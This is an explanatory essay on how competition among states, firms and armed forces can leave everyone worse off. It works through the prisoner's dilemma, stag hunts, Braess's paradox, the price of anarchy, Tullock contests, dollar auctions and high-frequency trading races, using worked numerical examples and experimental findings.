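# Can competition among states, firms and militaries end up benefiting no human?

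## What does it mean for a competition to benefit nobody?

Competition is rivalry over something that the rivals cannot all have in full, such as customers, territory, votes or rank. It usually benefits somebody. One rival wins, or the rivals' efforts help people who take no part, as when two shops cut their prices to attract each other's customers. But some competitions leave every rival worse off than it could have been, and each continues because stopping alone would leave it even worse off. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and researchers have used one of its simple models to describe this pattern among farmers, firms, nuclear powers and mating fish. It is harder to say whether states, firms and armed forces, each seeking its own advantage, could end up in a situation that benefits no human. The answer depends a good deal on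 what "worse off" and "nobody" mean, and game theory has fairly exact terms for most of these ideas.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of players, the strategies open to each, and their payoffs. A player is anyone whose choices affect the outcome: a person, a firm, a state, an army or a machine. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by that player's own standard, which need not be money and can include winning or feeling guilty.

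Two players, A and B, each choose between holding back and harming the other. Each cell below lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A harms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by harming. If A expects B to harm, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by harming. Harming is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore harm and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

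The cell with 1 and 1 is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A player who alone went back to restraint would drop from 1 to 0. No other cell is an equilibrium. At 3 and 3 either player can raise its payoff to 5, and at 5 and 0 the player with 0 can raise its payoff to 1.

An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another available outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Here 1 and 1 is strictly dominated, because both players do better with 3 and 3. The lopsided outcomes are not dominated. An outcome of 5 and 0 is bad for the player with 0, but any other outcome would be worse for the player with 5. So 1 and 1, which the players reach by reasoning separately, is the only outcome that both would agree to leave.

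This game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation, usually get credit for discovering it. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. In the version in Osborne's *Nash Equilibrium* (2004), two suspects sit in separate cells. If both stay quiet, each serves one year. If both inform on each other, each serves three. If only one informs, that one goes free and the other serves four.

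The argument doesn't require either player to be malicious or confused, or even to know the other's payoffs, because harming is the better reply to either choice the other makes. A promise wouldn't change this, because even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would get 5 by harming and 3 by holding back.

It is less clear whether people behave this way. Osborne called the laboratory evidence on single plays inconclusive. In two experiments with very low stakes, between 50 and 94 per cent of subjects chose the harmful option. In a later one, 78 per cent did so during the last ten of twenty rounds against changing opponents, and when subjects could talk face to face the figure ranged from 29 to 70 per cent. These results are hard to interpret, partly because a subject who cares about the other person is not playing the game that the experimenter wrote down. If the numbers in the table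 are dollars, and a player values each dollar going to the other at more than two-thirds of a dollar of her own, she will hold back whatever the other does, and there is no dilemma. Subjects who hold back in the laboratory may therefore have different payoffs from those in the table, so their restraint need not mean that the reasoning about the table is wrong.

### The assurance game

Now change one number. Let harming a player who holds back be worth 2 where it was worth 5.

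| | B holds back | B harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A harms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B harms, A still does better by harming, 1 against 0. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back, 3 against 2. The game has two Nash equilibria. Both players get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both harm, so both prefer the first. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if nobody leaves his post to chase a hare. Osborne uses the same numbers to model two countries deciding whether to arm, when the cost of weapons outweighs the benefit of having them against an unarmed neighbour.

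A's best choice now depends on how likely A thinks B is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, and the numbers measure how much better each outcome is as well as the order, then holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average and harming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* and harming is worth 1 + 4*p*, so harming is better at every value of *p*. With these payoffs, the advantage of harming grows as A trusts B more, because harming gains A more when B holds back than when B harms.

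How much trust an assurance game requires depends on the payoffs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used a version in which a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag alone is worth nothing. A hunter should then go for the stag only if he is more than 75 per cent sure that his partner will too. Someone who thinks the odds are even will hunt hare, which is why Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, wrote that rational players "need a measure of trust" to reach the better equilibrium. Cooperation is harder in larger groups, as Hume recognised when he observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If a hunt needs ten other people and each has a 90 per cent chance of staying at his post, independently of the rest, all ten will stay only about 35 per cent of the time.

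The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is never a best reply, so reassurance is useless until something changes the payoffs, such as a fine or the prospect of meeting again. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, cooperation is already the best reply to cooperation, and the players lack only confidence in each other. Some critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think the stag hunt is the better model of most real problems of cooperation, since a true prisoner's dilemma would have no solution. But *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) argues that the standard real-world remedies for prisoner's dilemmas turn them into assurance games, and that coordinating in those is difficult too.

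It is also hard to tell from outside which game two rivals are in, because the difference depends on how they rank an outcome that has not happened. Two heavily armed neighbours look much the same whether each would prefer to be the only one with weapons or each would disarm if it could be sure the other would too.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a competition benefits nobody may mean any of three things.

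The weakest sense is that the outcome is **worse than attainable**, meaning that every player does worse than they would have in some other available outcome. Osborne gives the example of two firms that sell the same product at either a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns $1,000. If only one cuts its price, it earns $1,200 and the other loses $200. If both cut, each earns $600. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms end up cutting their prices. Each earns $400 less than if both had charged the high price, but still makes money.

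A stronger claim is that competition leaves every player **worse off than before**. *Moloch*, an encyclopaedia entry by Ruby and Ravid on the AI Alignment Forum, describes scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications because their peers do. The total grant money doesn't change, and each scientist ends up with the same funding as at the start but less time for research.

The strongest claim is that a competition has **no human beneficiary**, meaning that it continues and no human is better off than they would be if it stopped. A clean example has to be invented. Suppose two countries line their border with guns that load and aim themselves, and then both peoples move away for good. The guns keep firing at each other, and no person is better off for it.

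Proving that the players could have reached a better outcome doesn't prove that they are worse off than before. For example, subtracting 2 from every number in the prisoner's dilemma table turns 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 3, 1, −1 and −2. The order of the outcomes stays the same, and so does the players' reasoning. But if zero stands for each player's position before the competition, the equilibrium is a gain of 1 for each player in the original table and a loss of 1 in the new one. The same proof shows that both players land on a dominated outcome in either case, so it can't establish whether they gained or lost. That depends on where they started, which is a fact from outside the game.

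Competition can keep rivals below their starting point only if something prevents them from recovering their old position by leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an optional prisoner's dilemma in which either player can decline to play. The payoff for declining, called the outside option, lies somewhere between that of mutual harm and that of mutual restraint. If it is 2 in the original table, mutual harm stops being an equilibrium, because either player would rather leave with 2 than stay for 1. The scientists can't recover their old position by leaving, because one who refuses to write more applications soon loses her place to a colleague who writes them.

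This combination is roughly what the blogger Scott Alexander called a multipolar trap, a competition in which each rival must give up something it values to keep up, and none ends up better placed. He described it in a July 2014 essay, "Meditations on Moloch". Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* traces that title to Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and, behind that, to a god who was said to demand the sacrifice of children. Alexander went on to argue about which competitors survive such a process, but the tools above are enough to explain the basic idea. Ruby and Ravid call this kind of trap a bad Nash equilibrium. They add that if all the scientists promised to cap their hours, each would have a reason to cheat, which makes their example a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game.

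A multipolar trap does not show that no human benefits, because its payoff table lists only the competitors. When competition for grants leaves scientists worse off, a consultant who edits their applications for a fee still gains, and the funding body may receive better proposals. One such person is enough to disprove the claim that nobody benefits.

Even if every competitor ends up worse off than before, blaming the competition requires showing that a better outcome was available. Two fishing fleets may both be poorer after ten years of rivalry because the sea got warmer, and they may still have done as well as they could.

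### Outcomes that nobody aimed at

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the subject as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. Such outcomes are emergent, meaning that they follow from the players' combined choices. In another of Osborne's examples, two farmers share a pasture. Each prefers to graze many sheep whatever the other does, but would rather both graze a few than both graze many. They both graze many and ruin the pasture, which neither intended, since each only wanted fat sheep.

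Calling an outcome emergent means that nobody intended it, which leaves open who benefits. The low prices that result when two firms compete are also emergent, and the firms' customers benefit from them.

### Who counts as somebody?

In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the suspects' failure to cooperate benefits the prosecutor, whom the table leaves out. He designed the offer to get two convictions, and he gets them when both suspects talk. The bank they robbed presumably benefits too. In the price war, much of the profit the firms lose is money their customers save. If the firms managed to keep the price high, they would get the outcome they prefer at their customers' expense.

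Competition can also benefit every rival while harming outsiders. Two mill owners on a river might race to expand and both prosper, while their waste kills the fish that a village downstream lives on. Economists call the village's loss an externality, an effect on someone other than the person who decides. The race is better for everyone than no race only if "everyone" excludes the village.

A different problem arises when the player is an organisation. Osborne's model assumes that each firm cares only about its profit. This is a reasonable simplification, but it is the firm's owners who enjoy the profit, if the firm pays it out. If the firm instead spends every gain on growing larger, the outcome may be good by the firm's standard, so far as it has one, while the owners receive no dividend and the staff are exhausted.

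An organisation may not even have a single standard. The philosopher Gregory Kavka suggested that one person's choice can be the outcome of a game between parts of that person. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a hungry person's health-conscious side wants a granola bar and the taste-conscious side wants chocolate gelato. Both sides would accept orange sherbet as second best. If each insists on its favourite, the person buys nothing, which both rank below the sherbet. The encyclopedia suggests that this picture may also fit corporations and governments, whose internal disputes are often public. An army and a navy that each insist on their own weapons programme can leave a government with a defence plan that neither service wanted, and a foreign observer will then take that plan to be what the state prefers.

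Leaders may also benefit from a competition when their countries do not. An arms race may cost two countries a great deal and make neither safer, but keep both defence ministers in office. In a payoff table with the states as players, each state gets 1 when both could have had 3. A table with the ministers as players would have different payoffs, and the ministers might not want the arms race to end.

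## When does self-interested competition serve the competitors, and when does it hurt them all?

The best argument that competition serves people is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. According to the theorem, a market in which everyone pursues their own interest and nobody plans the result will, under certain conditions, reach an efficient outcome. This means that no other way of making and sharing out goods would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

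The theorem depends on three main conditions. Buyers and sellers must be price-takers, each too small to move prices. Markets must be complete, meaning that everything people care about has a price, even something such as a payment if next year's harvest fails. And there must be no externalities, meaning that what one person makes or consumes affects others only through prices.

To prove this, suppose some other arrangement were better for Ann and worse for nobody. At market prices, Ann's share of it must cost more than she has to spend, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's share must cost at least what they have to spend, because if somebody could get something just as good for less, they could use the money left over to buy something better still (this assumes that people always want a little more of something). The new arrangement therefore costs more than everyone together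 has to spend. But what people have to spend equals the value of everything the economy owns and produces, since profits go to the firms' owners. Firms have already chosen the production plans that are worth most at those prices, so the economy can't produce anything worth more, and the better arrangement is impossible.

The argument depends on each condition. A firm that can move prices has no reason to choose the plan worth most at current prices. The sum leaves out anything that has no price. And if Ann's main complaint is her neighbour's smoke, she may be unable to buy the arrangement she prefers, however much money she has.

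When the theorem's conditions hold, no attainable alternative would make all the competitors better off. They also can't all end up worse off than before if the old arrangement is still possible, because returning to it would be such an alternative. But particular people can lose badly. A weaver whose customers leave for a cheaper mill becomes poorer, and the theorem doesn't rule out his loss, because any arrangement that restored his income might leave his old customers worse off. An efficient outcome can also be extremely unequal.

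In Osborne's price war, both firms would be better off if they both charged the high price, but their customers would be worse off. The theorem applies to customers as well as firms, so by its standard the high price is not an improvement for everyone.

When a few large firms compete, price-taking is the condition that usually fails. Suppose two airlines share a route, an extra passenger costs them $100, and both charge $180. A traveller who would pay $150 stays at home. Selling her a seat for $125 would benefit her and the airline and harm nobody, but an airline that can't tell her apart from its other passengers would have to cut the fare for all of them. More generally, according to *Inefficiency of smooth market mechanisms*, equilibria tend to be inefficient whenever the number of traders is finite.

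Between states, the most obvious failure is the externality. A household can buy bread without making its neighbours hungrier, but a state that buys missiles makes its neighbour less safe, and the price of the missiles doesn't include that loss. Markets are also incomplete, since a state can't buy an enforceable promise that its neighbour will never attack. And rivals for a fixed prize, such as a disputed province, may spend heavily on efforts that mostly cancel out.

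### Why most equilibria are inefficient, and why that matters less than it seems

Outside ideal markets, efficiency is the exception. In *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (1983; journal version 1986), Dubey proved that the Nash equilibria of games with smooth payoffs are generically inefficient. Payoffs are smooth if they change without jumps or kinks as the players adjust their choices. "Generically" means roughly that if an equilibrium is efficient and every player has room to adjust in either direction, an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can make it inefficient.

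In Dubey's illustration, two players each control one coordinate of a point, and each wants the point to be near their own favourite spot. For example, flatmate A might control the heating and flatmate B the volume of the music, on dials that run from 0 to 1. A would like both dials at 0.2, and B would like both at 0.8. Each one's payoff is minus the squared distance between the actual settings and their favourite. A sets the heating to 0.2, B sets the music to 0.8, and each gets −0.36. Both would do better with the two dials at 0.5, where each would get −0.18.

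If each flatmate turns their own dial by 0.01 towards the other's taste, A loses 0.0001 because the heating is slightly off and gains 0.0119 because the music is slightly quieter. B's net gain is the same. The theorem holds because each player in equilibrium has already adjusted its own choice until a small change makes almost no difference to itself, but the change usually does make a difference to someone else. A small exchange of favours would therefore nearly always benefit everyone. The flat would be an exception only if A and B happened to want the same temperature or the same volume.

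Competition can be inefficient and still benefit the competitors. Suppose two neighbours plant flowers in their front gardens. Each row is worth 1 to each of them, whoever planted it, and planting *x* rows costs the planter *x*²/2. Each neighbour plants one row, because planting more would add more to their costs than to their own enjoyment. Each gets 1 + 1 − ½, or 1.5. If both had planted two rows, each would have got 2. The equilibrium is therefore inefficient, but each neighbour is still 1.5 better off than with bare gardens. Dubey's theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss, which could be trivial.

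However, an efficient equilibrium can survive small changes in the payoffs if at least one player is at a corner of its range, such as a dial turned all the way down. When players choose between separate options, picking one with certainty counts as a corner. Mutual restraint in the assurance game is an efficient equilibrium of this kind, so it stays efficient if the numbers in the table shift a little.

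### Braess's paradox

Some inefficient equilibria leave everyone worse off than before. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can lengthen every driver's journey.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, and each wants only to arrive quickly. One route goes through town A and the other through town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each takes 45 minutes however many drivers use it. In equilibrium 2,000 drivers take each route, and everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched routes would take 65.01 minutes, because the narrow road on the other route would then carry 2,001 drivers.

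Then the government builds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The narrow road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so everyone now takes it instead of the 45-minute road from Start to B. From A, crossing to B and taking the narrow road to End also takes at most 40 minutes, which is faster than the wide road from A. So everyone uses both narrow roads.

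| Route | Minutes before the link | Minutes when everyone else uses the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start – A – End | 20 + 45 = 65 | 40 + 45 = 85 |
| Start – B – End | 45 + 20 = 65 | 45 + 40 = 85 |
| Start – A – B – End | not available | 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 |

Every journey now takes 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to one of the old routes would take 85. No driver gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though every journey takes 15 minutes longer than before the link opened.

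An extra option can't hurt someone in this way if she is acting alone, because she can ignore it. If all the drivers ignored the link, their trips would take 65 minutes again, but any one of them could then use it and arrive in about 40. Using the link is the better choice for each driver whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with 4,000 players.

The result depends on the number of drivers. With 2,000 drivers, the same link would cut the journey from 55 minutes to 40. With more than 9,000, the narrow roads would be so slow that nobody would use the link. The link makes everyone worse off only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers, so the example doesn't show that new roads, or new options in general, usually do harm.

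### Do people really behave like this?

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) tested the paradox with paid volunteers in two experiments, reported in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) describes the first experiment, based on a 2005 draft. Six groups of 18 American students chose routes on a computer. Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and the other three did the reverse. A narrow road cost each user 10 points for every player on it, and a wide road cost 210. In equilibrium, a journey costs 300 points without the link and 360 with it. Players received 420 points a round and kept what they didn't spend, so the link should have cut their earnings from 120 points to 60.

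Players divided about evenly between the two routes when there was no link, but when there was one, all of them were using it by the fortieth round. The order in which the groups played the two versions made no difference. Rapoport and colleagues concluded that experience leads players towards the equilibrium even though their earnings fall sharply. A second experiment, on a different network, gave weaker support for this conclusion.

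Aoki and colleagues repeated the simpler test with 144 Japanese students and got much the same result. All of them earned less when the link was there. When asked which version they would like to play next, 83 chose the link before they had tried it, but only 10 did after 40 rounds with it. The groups then played without the link again, and average earnings returned to their earlier level. So most of these students didn't foresee that the link would hurt them, but they recognised it after playing with it, and a decision that applied to the whole group reversed the loss.

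Giving players more information didn't raise their earnings. In *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, Gisches and Rapoport (2010) had 180 students choose routes through a larger network, for 60 rounds with two extra links and then 60 without them. After each round, half the groups saw everyone's routes and earnings. Players in the other groups saw only their own earnings and how many others had taken their route. With the extra links open, the better-informed players earned about 57 points a round and the others about 63. Both averages were above the equilibrium value of 50, apparently because players took time to settle into that bad outcome, and the better-informed players did so faster. Without the links, average earnings rose above 90 in both conditions.

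The size of these losses depends partly on how the experiments were designed. In the first experiment, the link raised the cost of a journey by only 20 per cent, but earnings halved because participants earned an allowance minus that cost. Gisches and Rapoport say they chose their allowance to strengthen the effect. The evidence from real roads is thinner, and they describe it as mostly anecdotal. For example, major road improvements in the centre of Stuttgart failed to bring the expected benefits.

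It's also unclear how far the results apply to small groups. Rapoport, Gisches and Mak (2022) argue in *Strategic Decisions in Directed Networks* that equilibrium predicts behaviour better in large groups than in pairs, because nobody in a crowd can reward or punish a particular person. When the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma many times, cooperation tends to fall at first and then recover. Two states or two firms that have dealt with each other for decades may be more like these pairs than like 18 anonymous drivers.

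### The price of anarchy

*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of a 1999 paper, proposed what is now called the price of anarchy, a measure of how much a lack of coordination can raise total cost. It is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that coordination would not lower the total cost.

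The simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 described drivers choosing between two roads. Suppose the wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow one takes 60*x* minutes when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it, and everyone's journey lasts 60 minutes. If a planner sent only a fraction *x* along the narrow road, the average journey would be

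60*x*² + 60(1 − *x*) = 60(1 − *x* + *x*²) minutes.

The average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when *x* is one half, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. The planner's solution cuts the trip to 30 minutes for half the drivers, but the half on the wide road still take 60. Because the price of anarchy is based on a total across people, it can be high even when many of them have nothing to gain from coordination.

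Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if delays rise in a straight line with traffic, and each driver is a negligible part of it, selfish driving never raises total travel time more than a third above the lowest possible, however complicated the network. Pigou's example reaches that limit. Gisches and Rapoport note that adding a link therefore can't raise travel times by more than a third either. The link in the 4,000-driver example raised them by 23 per cent. If the wide roads had taken 40 minutes instead of 45, it would have raised them from 60 minutes to 80, exactly a third.

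A guarantee of this kind assumes that people reach an equilibrium. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2015) treats this assumption as a serious drawback and looks for bounds that also cover players who are still learning by trial and error.

The limit of one third no longer holds when delays rise more steeply. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes 60*x*⁵⁰ minutes, so that delays stay small until it is nearly full. Everyone still takes it and needs 60 minutes. Sending just a tenth of the drivers along the wide road would cut the journey for the rest to under 20 seconds, and the average to a little over six minutes. The price of anarchy is now more than nine, and it grows without limit as delays get steeper.

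This can happen even without steep delays if the outcome is measured differently. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou considered computers that send data over identical parallel links, and measured the outcome by the load on the busiest link. If two computers each send one unit and pick one of two links at random, the busiest link carries two units half the time and one unit otherwise, an average of 1.5. A coordinator could always keep it at one. They proved that with two identical links the average load on the busiest link is never more than 3/2 times what a coordinator could achieve, but that this ratio grows without limit, although very slowly, as the number of links increases.

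The price of anarchy has no upper limit in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In Osborne's version, each suspect serves three years if both inform and one year if both stay silent, so the price of anarchy is 3. If the sentence for mutual informing were raised to 300 years, and the sentence for a suspect who stays silent while the other informs to 400, informing would still be the better choice whatever the other suspect did, and the price of anarchy would be 300.

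## Can rivals spend more on winning than the prize is worth?

Many rivals compete by spending money they can't get back, whether they win or lose. Firms pay for research, litigants pay lawyers and interest groups pay lobbyists. Economists call this a contest. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each player in a contest chooses how much to spend, so economists can work out how much of the prize's value the players spend competing for it.

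### Tullock's contest

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known model in 1980. It works like a raffle. There are *n* players and a prize worth *V*, and each player's chance of winning is its share of everything the players spend. If one player spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, its average payoff is

*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

Spending one more unit costs 1 and raises the average winnings by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)². The player should stop where these are equal, which means that *VY* = (*x* + *Y*)². All the players are in the same position, so suppose that each spends *x*. Then *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x* and total spending is *nx*. The condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)*x* = *n*²*x*², and so

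*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

Each player wins with probability 1/*n*, which is worth *V*/*n* on average. Subtracting what it spends leaves *V*/*n*². For a prize of 100, this gives:

| Players | Each spends | Total spending | Average gain for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

If the players all spent nothing and drew lots, each would have the same chance of winning and would keep the money they would otherwise have spent. With two players and a prize of 100, each would get 50 on average. But this isn't an equilibrium, because either player could win for certain by spending a penny.

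The best amount to spend also depends on how much a player expects its rival to spend. With two players and a prize of 100, a player does best by spending 25 if it expects its rival to spend 25, 16 if it expects 64, and nothing if it expects 100. The best amount is never more than 25, whatever the rival spends.

### All-pay auctions and the dollar auction

In Tullock's contest, a player who spends less than its rival can still win. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins and everyone pays. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) covers both with one formula, in which a player's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power. A power of 1 gives Tullock's contest, and an infinite power gives the all-pay auction. Even a power of 2 is enough to make two players spend 50 each on a prize of 100, so together they gain nothing.

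If two players bid for a prize worth 100 in an all-pay auction, neither can settle on a fixed amount, because the other could beat it by a penny. In equilibrium, each picks an amount at random, with everything from 0 to 100 equally likely. A player who spends 40 then has a 40 per cent chance of winning 100, so the average gain is zero, and the same is true of any other amount in that range. Each player spends 50 on average, so their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize, and half the time it is more than that.

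Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described the dollar auction as a paradox of escalation. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the losers must pay their bids too (in some versions, the runner-up is the only loser who pays). Players bid openly and can keep raising their bids. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes a bidder at 95 cents whose rival has just bid a dollar. Quitting would lose the bidder 95 cents, while winning at $1.05 would lose only five cents. The rival can then reason the same way. Shubik recommended playing the game at a party, since "the propensity to calculate does not settle in until after at least two bids".

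Shubik conjectured that the bidders would together pay more than a dollar even in equilibrium. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) proved in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that on average they don't. Suppose two people bid in steps of five cents, so the trailing bidder must add ten cents to their own bid to take the lead. In one equilibrium, the trailing bidder does this 90 per cent of the time. The extra ten cents therefore buys a one-in-ten chance that the rival will give up, which is worth exactly ten cents. Bidding again is exactly as good as quitting, so the bidding can continue for a long time. In the version of this equilibrium that is best for the auctioneer, the top bid passes a dollar about one time in eight, but the two bidders together pay only a dollar on average.

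There are many other equilibria. In the cheapest, the first bidder gets the dollar for five cents because everyone else expects a challenge to start an expensive duel. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation seen in classrooms may happen because bidders fail to settle on the same equilibrium, and that it may need no psychological explanation. A single auction can end at $1.50 in equilibrium, but if bidders paid more than a dollar on average over many auctions, they couldn't all have been playing one of these equilibria.

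### When staying out costs nothing, and when it doesn't

In all of these games a player can spend nothing and get nothing, so no equilibrium gives a player less than zero on average. A player facing an average loss would do better by not spending. Individual players can still lose. When ten players spend 9 each, nine of them end up 9 poorer, even though each had a small expected gain when it entered. A better result was possible for all of them, but on average they are no worse off than before.

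Competition can leave rivals worse off than before if they already own the prize. Suppose two firms split a market worth 100, with 50 each, and neither advertises. Then the government lifts a ban on advertising, and each firm's share of the market becomes its share of the total spent on advertising. The firms are now in Tullock's contest with a prize of 100, so each spends 25. Each still has half the market but keeps only 25 after paying for advertising. Neither can get its 50 back by refusing to advertise, because a firm that spends nothing while its rival spends 25 loses all its customers.

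The two firms spend the same amounts as two newcomers competing for a prize of 100, and all four end up with 25 each. The newcomers started with nothing, so each gains 25, while the firms started with 50 each, so each loses 25. With ten firms, the combined loss rises from 50 to 90, because each firm starts with 10 and ends with 1.

In equilibrium, a firm still ends up with at least its outside option, which is what it would keep if it spent nothing *while its rivals went on spending*. Suppose that two firms each have loyal customers worth 20 and compete for other customers worth 60. Each spends 15 and ends with 35, and no equilibrium could leave either with less than 20. So competition can leave a rival worse off than when it started, but by no more than it would lose by abstaining. Military spending can have this effect, because a country that disarms may lose territory it already holds.

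In a dollar auction, anyone can stay out at no cost before the first bid, but a bidder who has reached 95 cents loses 95 cents by quitting.

### How much do people overspend in experiments?

The floor applies only to equilibrium play, and people in contest experiments usually spend more than the equilibrium amount (reviewed in Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta 2012, *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*). In an early experiment on Tullock's contest, from 1989, pairs of subjects competed for $8. In equilibrium each would spend $2, but the average subject spent significantly more. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, compared 30 such experiments. Subjects overspent significantly in 28 of them, by between 10 and 256 per cent, with a median of 72 per cent.

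The more players there are, the less they can overspend before they lose money on average. Two players can spend up to twice the equilibrium amount, but four lose money once they exceed it by more than a third, and ten once they exceed it by more than a ninth. If four players competing for a prize of 100 each spent 72 per cent more than the equilibrium amount, they would spend 129 between them. In another experiment that Sheremeta describes, pairs overspent by 30 per cent, groups of four by 61 per cent and groups of nine by 230 per cent. The groups of nine spent almost three times what the prize was worth. In several experiments subjects lost money on average, although they could have kept what they had by spending nothing.

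One explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes. In an experiment with four players and a prize of 120, equilibrium spending was 22.5 each. Subjects who had 60 to spend averaged 29.3, and those who had only 40 averaged 21, close to the averages of 30 and 20 expected from random choices. Richer subjects may just be freer with their money, but the two experiments that found no significant overspending also gave subjects little to spend relative to the prize. The relation may not be simple, though, since *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports that across the same 30 experiments overspending first rises with subjects' budgets and then falls.

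Mistakes may also persist because the player who makes them loses little. Suppose three players each spend the equilibrium amount of 18.75 competing for a prize of 100, and a fourth spends twice that. The fourth player's average gain drops from 6.25 to 2.5, but the average gain of each of the other three drops to 1.25, so together they bear most of the loss.

Sheremeta argues that wrong guesses about the rival can't explain overspending, because the best reply to anything but the equilibrium amount is to spend less than that amount. This is true with two players, but with four, someone who expects the other three to hold back may do best to spend more. With a prize of 120, the equilibrium is 22.5 each, but the best reply to three rivals who spend 10 each is 30.

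People may also enjoy winning. In one experiment, subjects played 30 rounds for a real prize and then stated how much they would pay to win a prize of zero. More than 40 per cent paid something, and they also tended to spend more when the prize was real. Some of them may have been confused, or may have felt that the experimenter wanted a bid. If they did enjoy winning, they did better by their own standard than their monetary losses suggest. But to explain overspending of 72 per cent by itself, the enjoyment of winning would have to be worth 72 on top of a prize of 100, which seems like a lot for a laboratory game. Other experiments suggest that people want to do better than the other players, and Sheremeta later found that impulsive people overspend more.

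Contestants don't always overspend. In experiments on tournaments, where performance depends on effort and luck and the best performer wins, average effort is close to the equilibrium. When two contestants in a Tullock contest can talk first, they usually agree to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, subjects often settled the contest with a coin toss, even when one of them was stronger and the toss wasn't binding.

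### The race for speed in share trading

Trading firms compete in something close to an all-pay auction. Some post prices at which they will buy or sell a share. If the price of a related asset jumps in Chicago, the prices posted in London are out of date for an instant. The first firm to reach the exchange can trade at the old price, unless the firm that posted it cancels first. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes firms paying for microwave links, undersea cables and computers inside the exchange's data centre. They pay for these whether or not they win a particular race.

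These races are hard to study because ordinary market data record only the winners. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. For the average share in the FTSE 100 index, they found about one race a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. A race was worth only about £2 on average, but races made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

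Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races between high-speed traders act like a tax of about £5 on every £100,000 of other trading, and that ending them would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17 per cent. An exchange could end the races by collecting orders and processing them together at frequent intervals, so that traders would gain nothing by arriving a few microseconds earlier.

The prize for being fastest in the world's share markets is about $5 billion a year, by one estimate. The estimate doesn't include what firms spend on speed, so it can't show whether they spend more than they win. A trading firm can also close its fast-trading business, after which it would neither gain nor lose much from these races. But a slower firm that goes on posting prices will lose money to faster ones. Firms outside the top six took only about 20 per cent of the trades on offer in races, but they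 had posted 58 per cent of the prices that the winners traded against.

### Positional competition

The economist Robert Frank has argued that much ordinary spending is a contest over rank. He calls a good positional when its value depends on how it compares with what other people have. One of his examples is a house near a good school. If every family works longer hours to bid for one, house prices rise, but half the children still go to schools in the bottom half. If one family doesn't work longer hours, others outbid it, and it may have to accept a worse school than before.

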